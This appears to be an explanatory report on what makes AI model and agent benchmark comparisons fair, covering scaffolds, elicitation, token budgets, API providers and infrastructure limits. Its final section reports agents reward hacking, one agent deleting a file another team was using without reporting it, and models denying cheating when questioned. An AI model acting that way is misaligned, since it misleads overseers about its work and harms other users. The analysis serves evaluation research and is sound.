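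The main objection to a common scaffold is that it may suit one model by accident. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes an example in AssistantBench, a test of web research. The benchmark's instructions were to return a blank answer if the information couldn't be found, while the scaffold's were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models then explained why they weren't answering, and the grader counted the explanation as a wrong answer. A model that happened to return a blank instead would score higher without being any better at research.

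*Claw-Eval* gives two reasons to think that its scaffold doesn't favour Claude models. One is that other models led on some measures. This is weak evidence, since a scaffold could add several points to every Claude score and still leave another model ahead on some measures. The other is that the scaffold rejected only 3.3% of all tool calls as badly formed, and rejected fewer from several non-Claude models than from two of the Claude models. This is better evidence, but a scaffold can also favour a model in ways that don't affect how many calls it rejects.

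A more direct check is to run a second scaffold and see whether the gap between the models changes. Starace recommends this because it takes few resources and shows whether a result is fragile. *DCAS* goes further and recommends that evaluators use several scaffolds by default, because most papers on coding agents report only one, typically the one their model was trained on.

### The case for tuning

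Serious users will look for a setup that works well with their model, so a test in an unsuitable scaffold can underestimate the performance they will get. But it is hard to decide when tuning has been fair. According to Starace, METR once spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and did less tuning for the others it tested. When tuning is unequal, differences between models' scores partly reflect how much work the tester put into each.

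A developer's own product isn't always the best setup for its model. On FrontierBench, a set of 74 hard command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% in OpenAI's Codex in an evaluation by Harbor, which makes software for testing agents. Anthropic ran the same model in mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold it was using for its own models, and got 37.5%. Different teams ran the two evaluations and the difference is only about two tasks, so it may be chance, but the results don't suggest that the shared scaffold put OpenAI's model at a disadvantage.

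Tuning can also overfit a scaffold to the benchmark. If an evaluator tries many prompts on the benchmark's own tasks and keeps the best, part of the gain will be luck or tricks that work only on those tasks. In an extreme case, the Princeton team discovered that a scaffold from the official τ-bench repository included real benchmark tasks in its worked examples. The team had already paid for the runs and had to discard them. An evaluator can reduce the risk by tuning on one set of tasks and scoring on another, but few agent benchmarks have enough tasks to split this way.

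Epoch AI recommends choosing the setup to suit the purpose of the evaluation. A standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent is usually enough to compare models, but assessing what the best AI can do requires leading products such as Claude Code. Epoch AI warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks overfitting to the test and makes models hard to compare directly.

### Why the Princeton team came to doubt its design

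A Princeton team built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to make it practical to test models under the same conditions. The team reviewed earlier work on the leaderboard's nine benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had run four or more of the leaderboard's models with the same scaffold. Its software accepts any scaffold with a simple Python interface, runs it on hundreds of virtual machines, and records every model call and its cost. An evaluator can change the model, scaffold or benchmark without changing the other two.

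For most benchmarks, the team used a scaffold earlier researchers had designed for that kind of task. It also wrote a generalist scaffold and tested it on three benchmarks. The specialised scaffolds were more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The generalist scaffold was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons, so the better choice depended on whether accuracy or cost mattered more.

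This design works best if models and scaffolds are "loosely coupled", the team's term for when a scaffold that suits one model suits the others about as well. But in the leaderboard's own data for Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse and OpenAI's did better with one called SeeAct, so using either scaffold for every model would have favoured one company.

The jump in Claude Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score with Claude Code then led the team to write that the assumption might no longer hold. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the team said it was considering matching scaffolds to specific models. It also noted that outside scaffold builders, unlike the model's developer, can't tune the model to their scaffold.

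The doubt is reasonable, but one large jump doesn't show that common scaffolds are useless, because the problem may have been CORE-Agent in particular.

### The elicitation gap in safety testing

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a tester got a model to do and what it could do with better prompts, tools and settings. It matters most when testers want to know whether a model could do something dangerous. An agent that completes a cyberattack in a test has the ability, but one that fails may have failed because the tester didn't try hard enough. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that doesn't say how the model was elicited is really about a testing configuration.

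Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now long obsolete, scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. A safety tester who saw only the lower score would have badly underestimated the model's ability.

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured one part of the gap in *More compute, more capability* by changing how many tokens an agent could use. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On AISI's cyber tasks, raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' 80% time horizon, the length of task they complete four times out of five, from roughly 2 hours to 14. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model finished a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

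AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of a plateau. Using more tokens takes money but no particular skill, so a safety tester can't rule out that attackers could do it.

A low token limit can distort comparisons even when it is the same for every model. Newer models gained more from extra tokens, so a low limit hid part of their lead. For models released over the previous year, the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had kept the lower limit in its regular tracking so that results stayed comparable over time, but said this understated what models could do.

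More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual token budget. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) repeated 21 runs that had hit a limit of 5 million tokens, this time without the limit. Some agents improved substantially, but most still fell short. Another agent submitted a partial file and declared the task finished after using almost none of its token budget.

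The claim that poor elicitation held a model back can also become impossible to refute, since one can always say that a better tester would have got more. It is more useful to name a specific change and try it. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi disputes Anthropic's view that this model is weaker at biology than the larger Fable because it checks its work unproductively and over-engineers. thezvi argues that a smart user could correct both habits with better instructions, and that the testers may have set the reasoning effort too high. An evaluator could test both suggestions.

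### Equal tokens, equal money or equal time

Even when all models use the same scaffold, an evaluator has to decide what "the same budget" means. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of points to the success rate on its cyber tasks. Suppose three hypothetical models each gain 5 points per doubling. With 1 million tokens, A solves 50% of tasks, B 42% and C 44%. A and C cost $10 per million tokens, and B costs $2. A and B process 1 million tokens an hour, and C processes 4 million. A then leads if each model gets 1 million tokens, but B leads if each gets $10 (about 54%), and C leads if each gets an hour (54%).

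| Budget for each task | Model A | Model B | Model C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 50% | 42% | 44% | A |
| $10 | 50% | 54% | 44% | B |
| 1 hour | 50% | 42% | 54% | C |

B gets 5 million tokens for $10, which is 2.3 doublings and adds about 12 points. C gets two doublings in an hour, which adds 10 points. Each model scores highest under one definition of equality, even though its abilities stay the same.

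The Princeton leaderboard shows the effect with real models. It reports the Pareto frontier, the set of models with the best accuracy for a given number of tokens or dollars. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier in three of eight benchmarks but on the dollar frontier in only one. It cost $75 per million output tokens, while GPT-5 cost $10. Prices also change. OpenAI cut o3's price by 80% after its release. If evaluators publish token counts, readers can recalculate the costs later.

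Token prices are a poor guide to what a model costs to run, because models use different numbers of tokens. Starace divided total spending by the number of correct answers. On the easier GAIA questions with ReAct, Claude Opus 4.7 cost $0.24 per correct answer and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $0.44, even though Sonnet's tokens are cheaper. However, a model can look economical on this measure by solving easy tasks cheaply and failing the hard ones.

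Time is harder to measure fairly. The Princeton team ran many tasks at once, so delays from API limits could distort its timings. The team warns against treating these timings as representative of normal use. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark that gives every model up to 20 hours per task in one minimal scaffold and reports average cost and elapsed time.

Reasoning settings with the same name don't give every model the same token budget either. In the Princeton tests, "high" gave Anthropic's models 4,096 tokens for reasoning, while OpenAI doesn't disclose how many tokens its settings allow.

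### Cost and accuracy across scaffolds

*Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, used the Princeton data to study how scaffolds affect cost as well as accuracy. The researchers compared 18 models, mostly in a specialised scaffold and the Princeton team's generalist one. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a saving that large equals roughly two years of progress.

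Some scaffolds helped every model. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, a scaffold that lets the model debug its own code made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, changing the scaffold helped some models and hurt others. The models' rankings under the two scaffolds had a Kendall's τ of 0.17, so only about 58% of model pairs kept their order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. On SciCode, models mostly kept their order.

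They also report that model rankings in CORE-Agent and Claude Code are negatively correlated on CORE-Bench. For the four Claude models described earlier, the Spearman correlation is −0.4. This is weak evidence, because random rankings of four models would produce a correlation at least that negative 38% of the time.

Their broadest claim is that scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance than models do, after accounting for the benchmark and the cost of the run. Like the similar finding by Zhang and colleagues, this depends on which scaffolds and models are in the data. Better models also tend to cost more, so holding cost constant probably removes some of the difference between models. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline is just one generalist scaffold and that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks.

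They advise leaderboard designers who want to predict ordinary performance to use the scaffold that people will use in practice. To measure maximum capability, they suggest running several scaffolds and taking the best result, although choosing the best of several tries biases the score upward.

### When more reasoning lowers the score

Giving every model its maximum reasoning effort does not always let each do its best. In 21 of 36 comparisons on the Princeton leaderboard, more reasoning left accuracy the same or lower. Claude Opus 5 showed the same pattern clearly in 2026 on FrontierCode, a benchmark of 150 coding tasks from the software company Cognition.

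FrontierCode measures whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code change. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that a change scores zero if it fails any essential requirement, and otherwise earns points for quality. One criterion is whether the change touches only what it needs to. The researchers run each model five times at every available effort level and report its result at the best level.

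Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored highest on the 100 hardest tasks at medium effort, with 53.4%, and that its scores declined above high effort. At the upper settings, it tended to make unrequested improvements. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* describes a task in which the model changed a single character at the lowest setting, while at the second highest it also rewrote 34 lines of surrounding code.

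When Anthropic added a brief instruction to stay within the scope of the task, performance recovered on most of the affected tasks. The scores it published came from runs without that instruction. The recovery supports thezvi's argument that instructions can correct over-engineering, at least in coding.

The low scores at high effort are informative, because a user who chooses that setting and gives no such instruction will get the extra changes. However, they are a poor measure of whether the model can write an acceptable fix. Reporting each model's score at its best effort level avoids that problem, but gives a model with five settings more chances to score well by luck than a model with one.

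Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that models ran in different scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex and mini-SWE-agent. The leaderboard therefore compares each model together with the setup chosen for it. Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 53.4% to 47.5%, but this doesn't show how far apart they would be with the same scaffold and budget.

### What an evaluator has to state

Zhu and colleagues argue that evaluators should decide whether they are comparing models or complete systems before choosing what to hold constant, and should publish separate rankings for each. The table adapts their reporting rules to the two comparisons and adds details about tuning and budgets.

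| What to state | Common scaffold | Best setup for each |
|---|---|---|
| What competed | The models | Each model together with its scaffold |
| Scaffold | Its version, and any model its designers built it for | The version used with each model |
| Tuning | Any adjustments, and which models the evaluator tried them on | Time spent and setups tried for each model, and the tasks used for tuning |
| Budget | The limit in tokens, money or time, and how runs that reached it were scored | The same, plus the effort level chosen for each model and its scores at other levels |
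| Claim | "A beat B in this scaffold at this budget" | "A in this setup beat B in that one" |

Both kinds of report also need to state the versions of the tasks and grader, the rules for retries, and the uncertainty in the results. They may also need to explain which models produced the score. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 on FrontierBench, safety filters blocked requests in 26% of the attempts and the older Opus 4.8 took over, so the score partly reflects Opus 4.8's performance.

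Evaluators should also state gaps in their testing. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) says that a short testing window allowed only one effort level, high, on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Without that note, a reader might have assumed the score was the best from several settings.

If an evaluator updates the scaffold, Zhu and colleagues recommend running some of the same models with both versions. If all the scores shift by about the same amount and the models stay in the same order, the evaluator can keep old and new results in one series. Otherwise, the evaluator should start a new ranking.

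## Prompts, API providers and machines

Two evaluators can use the same model, tasks and scaffold and still test under different conditions. They may word the questions differently, reach the model through different companies' servers, or give an agent more memory and time. Most publications omit these details. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, searched more than 35,000 machine-learning papers and found that few named the software that ran the model.

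### How formatting used to reverse comparisons

Trivial changes to a prompt's format could greatly change older models' scores. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tried ten prompt formats on each of 53 tasks, changing only details such as the capitalisation of labels like "Passage" and "Answer", the punctuation after them and the spacing. The median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and for LLaMA-2-13B the gap reached 76 points on one task.

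Giving both models the same format didn't make a comparison fair, because a format that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other model led by at least 2 points in a different format about 14% of the time. In about three quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. A significance test accounts for the choice of questions but not the choice of format, so each result would have looked conclusive on its own. Studies from 2024 found that reordering the answer options could also change a model's score on multiple-choice questions.

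### Why prompts matter less for reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, seem much less sensitive to such changes. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss at high reasoning effort on GPQA-Diamond, the differences in score were within the noise. Prompts could still have an effect, because one run on 198 questions would usually miss a true difference of 5 points.

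Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, ran a larger test of eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. The models answered under three prompts: a bare question, a detailed method with an expert persona, and an instruction to reply with only a letter. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the results ruled out differences of more than 2 points between prompts. Shuffling the answer options had no meaningful effect either. However, both models answered about 98% or 99% of the questions correctly, which left little room for any prompt to change the score.

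Ku could not establish the same for two small models that scored around 60%, but the test was probably too small. If changing the prompt switches more than about 15% of a model's results between right and wrong, a test of 1,037 questions is too small to establish equivalence within 2 points, even if the total scores are identical.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's technical report on an open model, covers harder tests and three small reasoning models. The researchers averaged eight runs for each prompt, and the standard deviation of these averages across prompts was 0.3 to 1.9 points on science, general knowledge, maths and coding. Some of that is ordinary variation between runs, which averaging eight of them doesn't fully remove.

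### Where prompts still matter

Models that answer with little or no reasoning remain more sensitive. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. It asked the models for just the answer letter and ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The table shows how many points the models lost on average from the most harmful change of each kind.

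| Model | Typos and altered words | Extra characters around the prompt | Added text, such as a persona | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Luck inflates these losses somewhat, since most are the worst of several variants and all come from single runs. The typos matter more to users than to people comparing published scores, because evaluators rarely add typos on purpose. The other three columns are closer to how evaluators' prompts differ, and in those Claude lost less than 2 points and GPT-5 lost up to 5.7.

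When Claude reasoned step by step, its average loss from typos and similar damage fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Reasoning may help more when only the instructions change, as in Ku's test, than when the question itself is damaged.

Romanou and colleagues also report that a single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. This is weak evidence of instability, because even two neighbours swapping places counts as a new ranking, and the researchers didn't repeat the unaltered test to see how often this happens by chance. But adding quotation marks or line breaks changed the ranking more. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the correlation with the original ranking fell to between 0.63 and 0.67, whereas a single swap of neighbours would leave it at 0.94.

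An evaluator who wants to use the best prompt for each model will find it hard to identify, even after trying many. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ranked 20 prompts for each of three small open models, using five random samples of questions from two old benchmarks. With 200 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Mistral-7B had a different best prompt in each of the five samples. With 200 school maths problems, the rankings for Phi-3-mini had an average correlation of 0.91 between samples, but two samples agreed on the best prompt only 20% of the time. Bad prompts were easy to identify, but the good ones scored too similarly to tell which was best.

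Du and colleagues propose choosing a prompt whose scores have a high average and low variance. They say that on the maths problems this method always did at least as well as choosing the prompt with the highest average, but in their results it did worse in two of nine cases. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores over several plausible prompts, which avoids picking one.

Prompts can matter more for agents, because the instructions affect every step of a run. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) describe a scaffold they developed at Amazon for models from several companies. They found that a numerical target, such as making at least 50 tool calls, helped Claude models. With the same prompt, Gemini and Grok models often made empty calls until they reached the number, and a general instruction to use tools as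 much as possible worked better for them. An evaluator who wrote a prompt while testing it on Claude, then used it for every model, would have put the others at a disadvantage.

### How an API provider changes a score

Evaluators usually reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to a company's servers. Many companies offer the same open model, and Epoch AI considers the choice of provider the largest source of variation in how evaluators access models. It ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, kept everything else the same and averaged four runs. If a request failed, it tried up to three more times and then counted the answer as wrong. Every model's score depended on the provider, and Epoch AI found several causes:

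- Some providers returned rate-limit errors, which mean that a user has sent too many requests, and each lost request counted as a wrong answer.
- Some returned empty or cut-off answers, even though the model had not reached its length limit.
- Some allowed shorter answers than they advertised. gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA-Diamond, so Epoch AI excluded providers with lower limits.
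- Amazon Bedrock didn't receive the reasoning setting from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. gpt-oss-120b therefore performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

If a model would answer a share p of the questions correctly, but the provider loses a share e of the requests at random and these count as wrong, the measured score is p(1 − e). With 5% of requests lost, a model that should score 80% gets 76%, and a reader can't tell that from a real difference of 4 points. Cut-off answers aren't random, though, because they mostly affect models that reason at length.

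Epoch AI counted errors as wrong answers only for this experiment. For its public benchmark results, it normally resolves errors before reporting a score. This removes the effect of rate limits, but it doesn't help when a provider ignores a reasoning setting, because the server returns a normal answer instead of an error.

Providers also served GLM-4.6, then a new model, noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Providers tend to fix such faults over time, but evaluators want to test models as soon as they come out. An early comparison can therefore underestimate a new open model relative to a closed one that runs on its developer's own servers.

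### The 23-point gap between two interfaces

The way an evaluator's software communicates with the server can matter even more. MiniMax (2025), the developer of the open model M2, explains that M2 reasons between tool calls and needs its earlier reasoning at later steps. OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions interface doesn't support sending that reasoning back, so M2 loses its earlier plans and conclusions when evaluators run it through that interface.

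| Benchmark | Earlier reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning discarded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 87 | 64 | 23 points |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

Epoch AI cites the 23-point gap between two interfaces. MiniMax's explanation shows that the important difference between them is whether the model gets its reasoning back. MiniMax now offers an extended version of the OpenAI-style interface that returns the reasoning in a separate field, so the evaluator's software can include it in the next request. The figures are MiniMax's own, and the company has an interest in steering people towards its API. Still, a model that doesn't reason between tool calls would lose nothing from the standard interface, so using that interface for every model could change which one wins.

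Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, had similar trouble. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, users kept reporting odd benchmark scores, and wrong sampling settings explained a significant portion of them. The company made its API enforce the right settings, but then found widespread differences between its API and other providers'. It has since released a tool for checking providers, with tests that include long maths answers and tool calls. The full check takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. An evaluator who runs a check like this first can find a faulty provider before it affects any scores.

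### The software that runs the model

Some of the differences between providers come from the software on their servers. Pape and colleagues tested five popular packages against a reference package, using the same model weights, prompts and hardware, and a temperature of 0. They ran five small open models on four benchmarks. Across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the median gap between the best and worst package was about 3.3 points, and the largest was 16.6. Both gaps above 10 points arose because a model scored unusually low in one package, Ollama.

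The models ranked in the same order as with the reference package in 19 of 20 cases. In the other case, one model overtook another by a single question out of 198. But most of these models were far apart in ability, so the result is weak evidence about close rivals.

Providers can also store a model's weights at lower precision, which saves memory but can make answers worse. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, compared 19 services offering gpt-oss-120B and found that a combined quality score ranged from 73.8 to 78.6. They report a larger gap on a maths competition and attribute it to lower precision, but give its size as 9.5 points in one place and 12.5 in another.

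### Why extra memory changes the test

Agents install software and run programs, so they also depend on the machine that the evaluator provides. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of the tasks in its runs were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

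The cause was the way Anthropic enforced memory limits. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of a machine. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a limit at which the system shuts it down. Anthropic had set both to the amount the benchmark specifies, so even a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The official leaderboard used a service that allowed such spikes.

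Anthropic then tried six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. These are the results it reports for three of them:

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as specified | 5.8% | |
| Up to 3 times as much | 2.1% | No detectable change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

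At first, preventing crashes hardly raised the score, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. When resources went from three times the specified amount to unlimited, the score rose by almost 4 points, while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points. Even if every run saved from a crash had succeeded, those runs would explain less than half of the increase.

Anthropic explains the rest with examples such as bn-fit-modify, a task that involves fitting a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large set of data science software. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out before the agent has written any solution code. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves using Python's standard library, which takes much less memory. A tight limit therefore tests whether the agent can solve the problem with little memory,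 while a generous one tests whether it can solve the problem at all. Both are reasonable to test, but they can favour different models.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 tasks ten times each and found that scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the memory, but it gives no p-value. If Claude's results vary between runs as much as those of the open models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the standard error would be about 1 point, so the increase could be due to chance.

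Anthropic found that more resources helped all the Claude models it tested, but by different amounts. Gupta and colleagues tested more models, running each on Terminal-Bench 2.0 five times with the usual memory and time limits and five times without.

| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | 68.8% | 73.7% | 4.9 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
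| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.7% | 74.2% | 9.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.6% | 43.4% | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 |

GPT-5.2 went from 6 points behind GPT-5.2-codex to 1 point ahead. That may be luck, because the 7-point swing has a standard error of about 4.4 if the four scores are independent. The pattern is more consistent among the six Claude models, where the four strongest gained between 5.6 and 9.4 points and the two weakest gained less than 2. Removing the limits doesn't help a model that couldn't do the tasks anyway, so the limits probably reduced the stronger models' measured lead.

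### Time limits reward speed

Buchanan and colleagues looked at time limits separately, using the repaired version of Terminal-Bench. More than half of failed attempts had run out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, a basic scaffold from the benchmark's developers, but most of that gap disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as much time. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. The agents could solve most of the same tasks in either scaffold, but they were slower in Terminus-2.

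An agent's speed also depends on the API provider. In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, the slowest provider produced 248 tokens a second and the fastest 2,988. Generating 500,000 tokens would take an agent about 34 minutes on the slowest provider and less than 3 minutes on the fastest. With a 30-minute limit, the same model could fail on one and succeed on the other. Anthropic has also seen pass rates change with the time of day, probably because servers respond more slowly when they are busy, but it hasn't measured this formally.

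### Whether to doubt leads of less than 3 points

Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on agent leaderboards unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. It reasons that moderate changes in resources moved scores by just under 2 points, and that sampling error adds another 1 to 2 points.

The warning is sensible, but 3 points is too low a threshold for Terminal-Bench. Gupta and colleagues made 445 attempts per model, and their 95% intervals still extended about 4 points either side of each score. Two equally good models could easily score 3 points apart even on identical machines. When the machines differ, a much larger gap can also be misleading, since removing the limits raised scores by 6 points in Anthropic's test and by almost 12 for GPT-5.2.

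A 2-point lead can still be real on a large benchmark with matched machines. The 3-point figure comes mainly from Claude models on a single benchmark, so an evaluator would do better to measure the effect directly, by running some of the models under two resource settings and checking whether the gap between the models changes.

### How Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its limits

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the resources guaranteed to each container and the limit at which the container shuts down. The gap between the two should be wide enough to prevent needless crashes, but narrow enough that scores at either level differ by no more than noise.

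The Terminal-Bench team followed this approach for version 4.0, with help from Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study. They ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then chose a setting that didn't affect the results. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which the leading models rarely or never reach.

Snorkel AI, a company that contributed to Terminal-Bench, said some tasks in version 3.0 had failed because the budget was too small for the work. On that version's leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex led Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code by 0.6 points, or less than half a task, so a few such failures could have decided the order.

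The new settings suit some models better than others. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output limit, so its score may be too low. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and the team hadn't turned on a setting that allows longer outputs.

The calibration method also works poorly with few runs, because almost any difference then falls within the noise. And if agents are given plenty of time and memory, the results may not reflect how they perform with the resources users give them.

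The team now numbers its releases according to what evaluators have to redo. If the first number changes, they have to run the models again. If the second changes, they have to regrade existing runs, and if the third changes, old results remain valid. Changing the resources requires new runs, so scores from versions 3.0 and 4.0 shouldn't be ranked together.

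## What recent published comparisons do and do not show

Published comparisons rarely include everything a reader needs to check them. But the number of tasks and the averaging method are often enough to tell which claims a ranking can support.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests. One of the tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut to get credit instead of doing the job properly. The tracker gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each scenario variant five times.

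| Model | Cheating rate | Equivalent number of scenarios | Largest possible standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.2 | 1.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 12.7 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 15.7 | 9.7 |

The third column is the rate multiplied by 25. Every scenario counts equally, so an agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% is what one cheating run out of five in a single scenario would produce. (Faisal writes that Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios, but that would be a fifth of one scenario. The figure is a share of runs.)

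Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are 3.3 points apart, which is equivalent to about 0.8 of one of the 25 scenarios. One scenario in which Claude usually cheats and Astra doesn't could explain the whole gap. The gap between Grok 4.7 and Astra is equivalent to 12.5 scenarios, so Grok must have cheated more often than Astra in at least 13.

The last column shows the worst case for independent scenarios. If the scenario rates average p, their variance can't exceed p(1 − p), and it reaches that limit only if the agent always or never cheats in each scenario. Even then, Grok's rate is about five standard errors above Astra's. Scenarios in the same environment may have similar results, but even if the agent always or never cheated in each of the 11 environments, the gap would still be more than three standard errors. The order of Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash is much less certain. Their rates are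 12 points apart, and the standard error of that gap could be as large as 14 points.

Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also cheated in 4.1% of runs. Astra's 0.8% lies outside that interval, but this doesn't establish a real difference, because Astra's rate is also uncertain. If Faisal's is a 95% interval, the standard error for Opus 5.5 is about 1.7 points. Astra's would be about 0.8 points if all its cheating occurred in one scenario. The 3.3-point gap between the models would then be 1.8 times its standard error (p = 0.08), just short of significance at the 5% level. This assumes that the interval accounts for the choice of scenarios. If it covers only repeat runs of the same 25 scenarios, it doesn't show how the models would behave in others.

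Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, but this also stops outsiders from judging whether each scenario detects real cheating. In one example Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The test counts crossing a boundary as reward hacking, but some readers would call the deletion careless.

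A low cheating rate doesn't make a model the safest overall either. Google's newest Gemini models did worse than the leaders on reward hacking, but were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working on 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models appear on the tracker.

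The results support the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats far less than Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash on tasks like Gray Swan's. They do not establish whether it cheats more or less than Claude Fable 5.2. Anyone who chooses two models to compare after seeing the table also has to account for the 190 possible pairs among 20 models.

The tracker also includes public competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards. In the November competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, or about 219,000 per model. If the attempts were independent, the standard error would be roughly 0.04 percentage points. But only 1,179 people succeeded, averaging 133 successes each. A few skilled attackers may therefore strongly influence a model's score, so evaluators should treat each person's attempts as a cluster.

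### What it means that every model cheated

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published results on whether five leading models cheat in cybersecurity work. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and most didn't admit it when questioned.

This finding doesn't rank the five models, because even a model that rarely cheats will do so at least once if the evaluator runs enough tests. If a model cheats in a share p of independent runs, the probability that it cheats at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table applies this formula to three of Gray Swan's rates.

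| True cheating rate | 20 runs | 100 runs | 500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 15% | 55% | 98% |
| 4.1% | 57% | 98% | more than 99.9% |
| 50.9% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |

With 500 runs per model, an evaluator would almost certainly see all three models cheat at least once, even though the highest cheating rate is more than 60 times the lowest. To compare the models, a reader needs the number of cheating runs and the total number of runs for each.

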